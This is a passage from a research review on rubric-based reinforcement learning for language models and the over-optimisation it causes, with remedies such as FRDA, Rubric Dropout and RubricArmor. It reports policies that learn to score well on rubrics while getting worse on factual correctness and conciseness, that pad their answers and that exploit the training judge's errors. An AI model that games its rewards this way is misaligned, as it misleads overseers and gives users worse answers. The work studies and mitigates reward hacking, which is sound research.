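$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,C)}\right]$$

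This *self-internalization gap* is negative on average and approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising to the end, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. The result is promising for teams without a trusted judge, though it comes from one training run per setting.

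A better judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The policy had therefore learned to satisfy the rubric's criteria while getting worse on qualities they didn't cover.

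### Qualities that the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that an imbalance in the rubric criteria causes over-optimisation. In their data, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria that check whether claims are true or that forbid something. During training, the policy's success rate on the first kind rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success rate on the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in an answer more easily than all the ways an answer can be misleading or verbose. This evidence is correlational, since they didn't train on a rebalanced rubric.

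In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) find a similar trade-off within a single rubric score. They used GPT-5.4 to sort each field's criteria into a few broad qualities, which for chat were instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. As Qwen3-4B trained on chat prompts, its total score rose but its score on conciseness criteria fell steadily. Qualities with many heavily weighted criteria improved at the expense of those with few.

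Their first remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), normalises each quality's score separately, as GDPO does with separate rewards, and gives all the qualities equal weight. Averaging the raw scores equally produced a worse policy than the ordinary sum did (64.8% against 67.4% on Arena-Hard), plausibly because the qualities whose raw scores vary most dominate the comparison, as helpfulness did in the earlier example.

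Xia and colleagues compared FRDA directly with Rubric Dropout. The table gives average scores between steps 400 and 600, all for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | Arena-Hard v2 | ResearchQA | GPQA Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Weighted sum | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Sum with 30% dropout | 68.7 | 81.8 | 43.9 | 55.5 |
| Sum with 50% dropout | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
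| FRDA | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

FRDA led clearly in chat and science but only tied with dropout in medicine, where the weights were already fairly balanced. The improvement on GPQA Diamond is especially useful evidence because that benchmark is scored against answer keys, not by a judge's preferences. Total rubric rewards rose equally fast with FRDA and the plain sum, so slower training alone doesn't explain FRDA's advantage.

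Normalising can't help with a quality the rubric never mentions. To cover such qualities, Xia and colleagues add the score of a general reward model, minus the part that the rubric scores already predict. Combined with FRDA, this reached 79.6% on Arena-Hard, compared with 77.1% for the reward model alone and 78.1% for a plain sum of the two rewards. They tested it only in chat because they had no suitable reward models for medicine or science. The method also brings back a learned reward model, with all the weaknesses that rubrics were meant to avoid.

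### Repairing a rubric before training

Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before a policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, RubricArmor, in which one language model writes a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to one that also places Paris in Asia. If a judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The new version is accepted only if the bad answer loses points and a reviewer finds the valid criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without a change.

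Across nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for those from *Chasing the Tail*'s method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing actual bad answers. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria.

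Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies of 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, *Chasing the Tail*'s rubrics were slightly ahead on ordinary win rates, but RubricArmor's were ahead after adjusting for length and style. This suggests that the policy trained with RubricArmor pads its answers less, but it is only indirect evidence about over-optimisation because the comparison doesn't track a gold score past its peak. The method also catches only defects that the attacking model finds and the judge recognises, so a policy trained for hundreds of steps may find others.

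### Testing the explanations against each other

Length is the most obvious explanation, because trained policies write such long answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the response limit for the policy trained on the summed reward. Its answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. In a separate test where both policies had the same 2,048-token limit, a judge preferred ProRubric's answers to the summed-reward policy's in 83% of decided medical comparisons and 79% in science. Padding is therefore mostly a symptom of over-optimisation, and a shorter answer can still leave out the vital decision.

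A stronger KL penalty prevented over-optimisation only by keeping the policy from learning. With a coefficient of 0.04, policies trained on either reward stayed close to the untrained model in appropriateness, coverage and length. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' result for learned reward models and gives teams little reason to expect a KL penalty to compensate for a faulty rubric.

Changing the weights didn't help either. Tripling the weight of critical medical criteria and giving formatting and duplicate criteria no weight resulted in an appropriateness of 25.3. *Rubric Dropout* reports a similar failure for POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which a prompt's answers differ most. Its late gold score in medicine was 27.0%, below the unmodified rubric's 28.2%. FRDA's success in chat suggests that balance matters there, but only after normalisation.

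The test with another judge is less conclusive. GPT-5.6-luna, from a different model family, ranked the medical policies almost exactly as the original evaluator had, so the fall in appropriateness isn't specific to one evaluator. But the researchers changed only the judge that evaluated the finished policies, so the test can't rule out errors by the training judge as a cause. Those errors may well have contributed, because after training, a judge from the training judge's family accepted answers on nearly half of the physician criteria where the evaluator didn't, up from about a quarter before. Mahmoud and colleagues did change the training judge, which reduced the harm without removing it. The sum and the training judge's errors probably both contribute to the harm.

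The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on answers that a rubric had scored as the best of six. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model, and its HealthBench coverage matched ProRubric's. Rubrics can therefore select good answers without causing a collapse, which starts when a policy is optimised for high scores over hundreds of steps. Fine-tuning did reduce performance elsewhere, including a fall of 12 points on GPQA Diamond for the 8B model.

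The fields differ too much for one explanation to cover them all. Training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Medical criteria often reward a mention, which is easy for the policy to add. Science criteria more often require a derivation, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. Correct but unrequested material still raised the reward in every field. Grouping the science criteria without changing their wording recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so in science the wording mattered as well as the sum. The researchers have no firm explanation for the improvement in writing.

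The choice of gold score also affects when a policy seems to fail. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps of training on the sum, whereas in *Rubric Dropout* the medical gold score rose for about 240 steps. The gold judge in *Rubric Dropout* is stricter than the training judge, but it still grades each conversation against a list of criteria, so its score is closer to a measure of coverage than of appropriateness. A team tracking only that score could miss an early fall in appropriateness, and it is unclear whether dropout would prevent one.

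All these gold scores come from language models, even when physicians wrote the criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main evaluator in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). The gap was wider on criteria about how complex a response should be (0.45 against 0.57), and those criteria matter most when the complaint is excessive detail.

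Judges can also reach opposite verdicts. In blind comparisons of science answers without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum in 90.3% of decided cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2%. Nobody can say whether that training made the answers better or worse until scientists read them.

Nearly all the runs used GRPO on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, using the weaker medical judge. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so making the policy larger did not reduce exploitation of that judge's mistakes.
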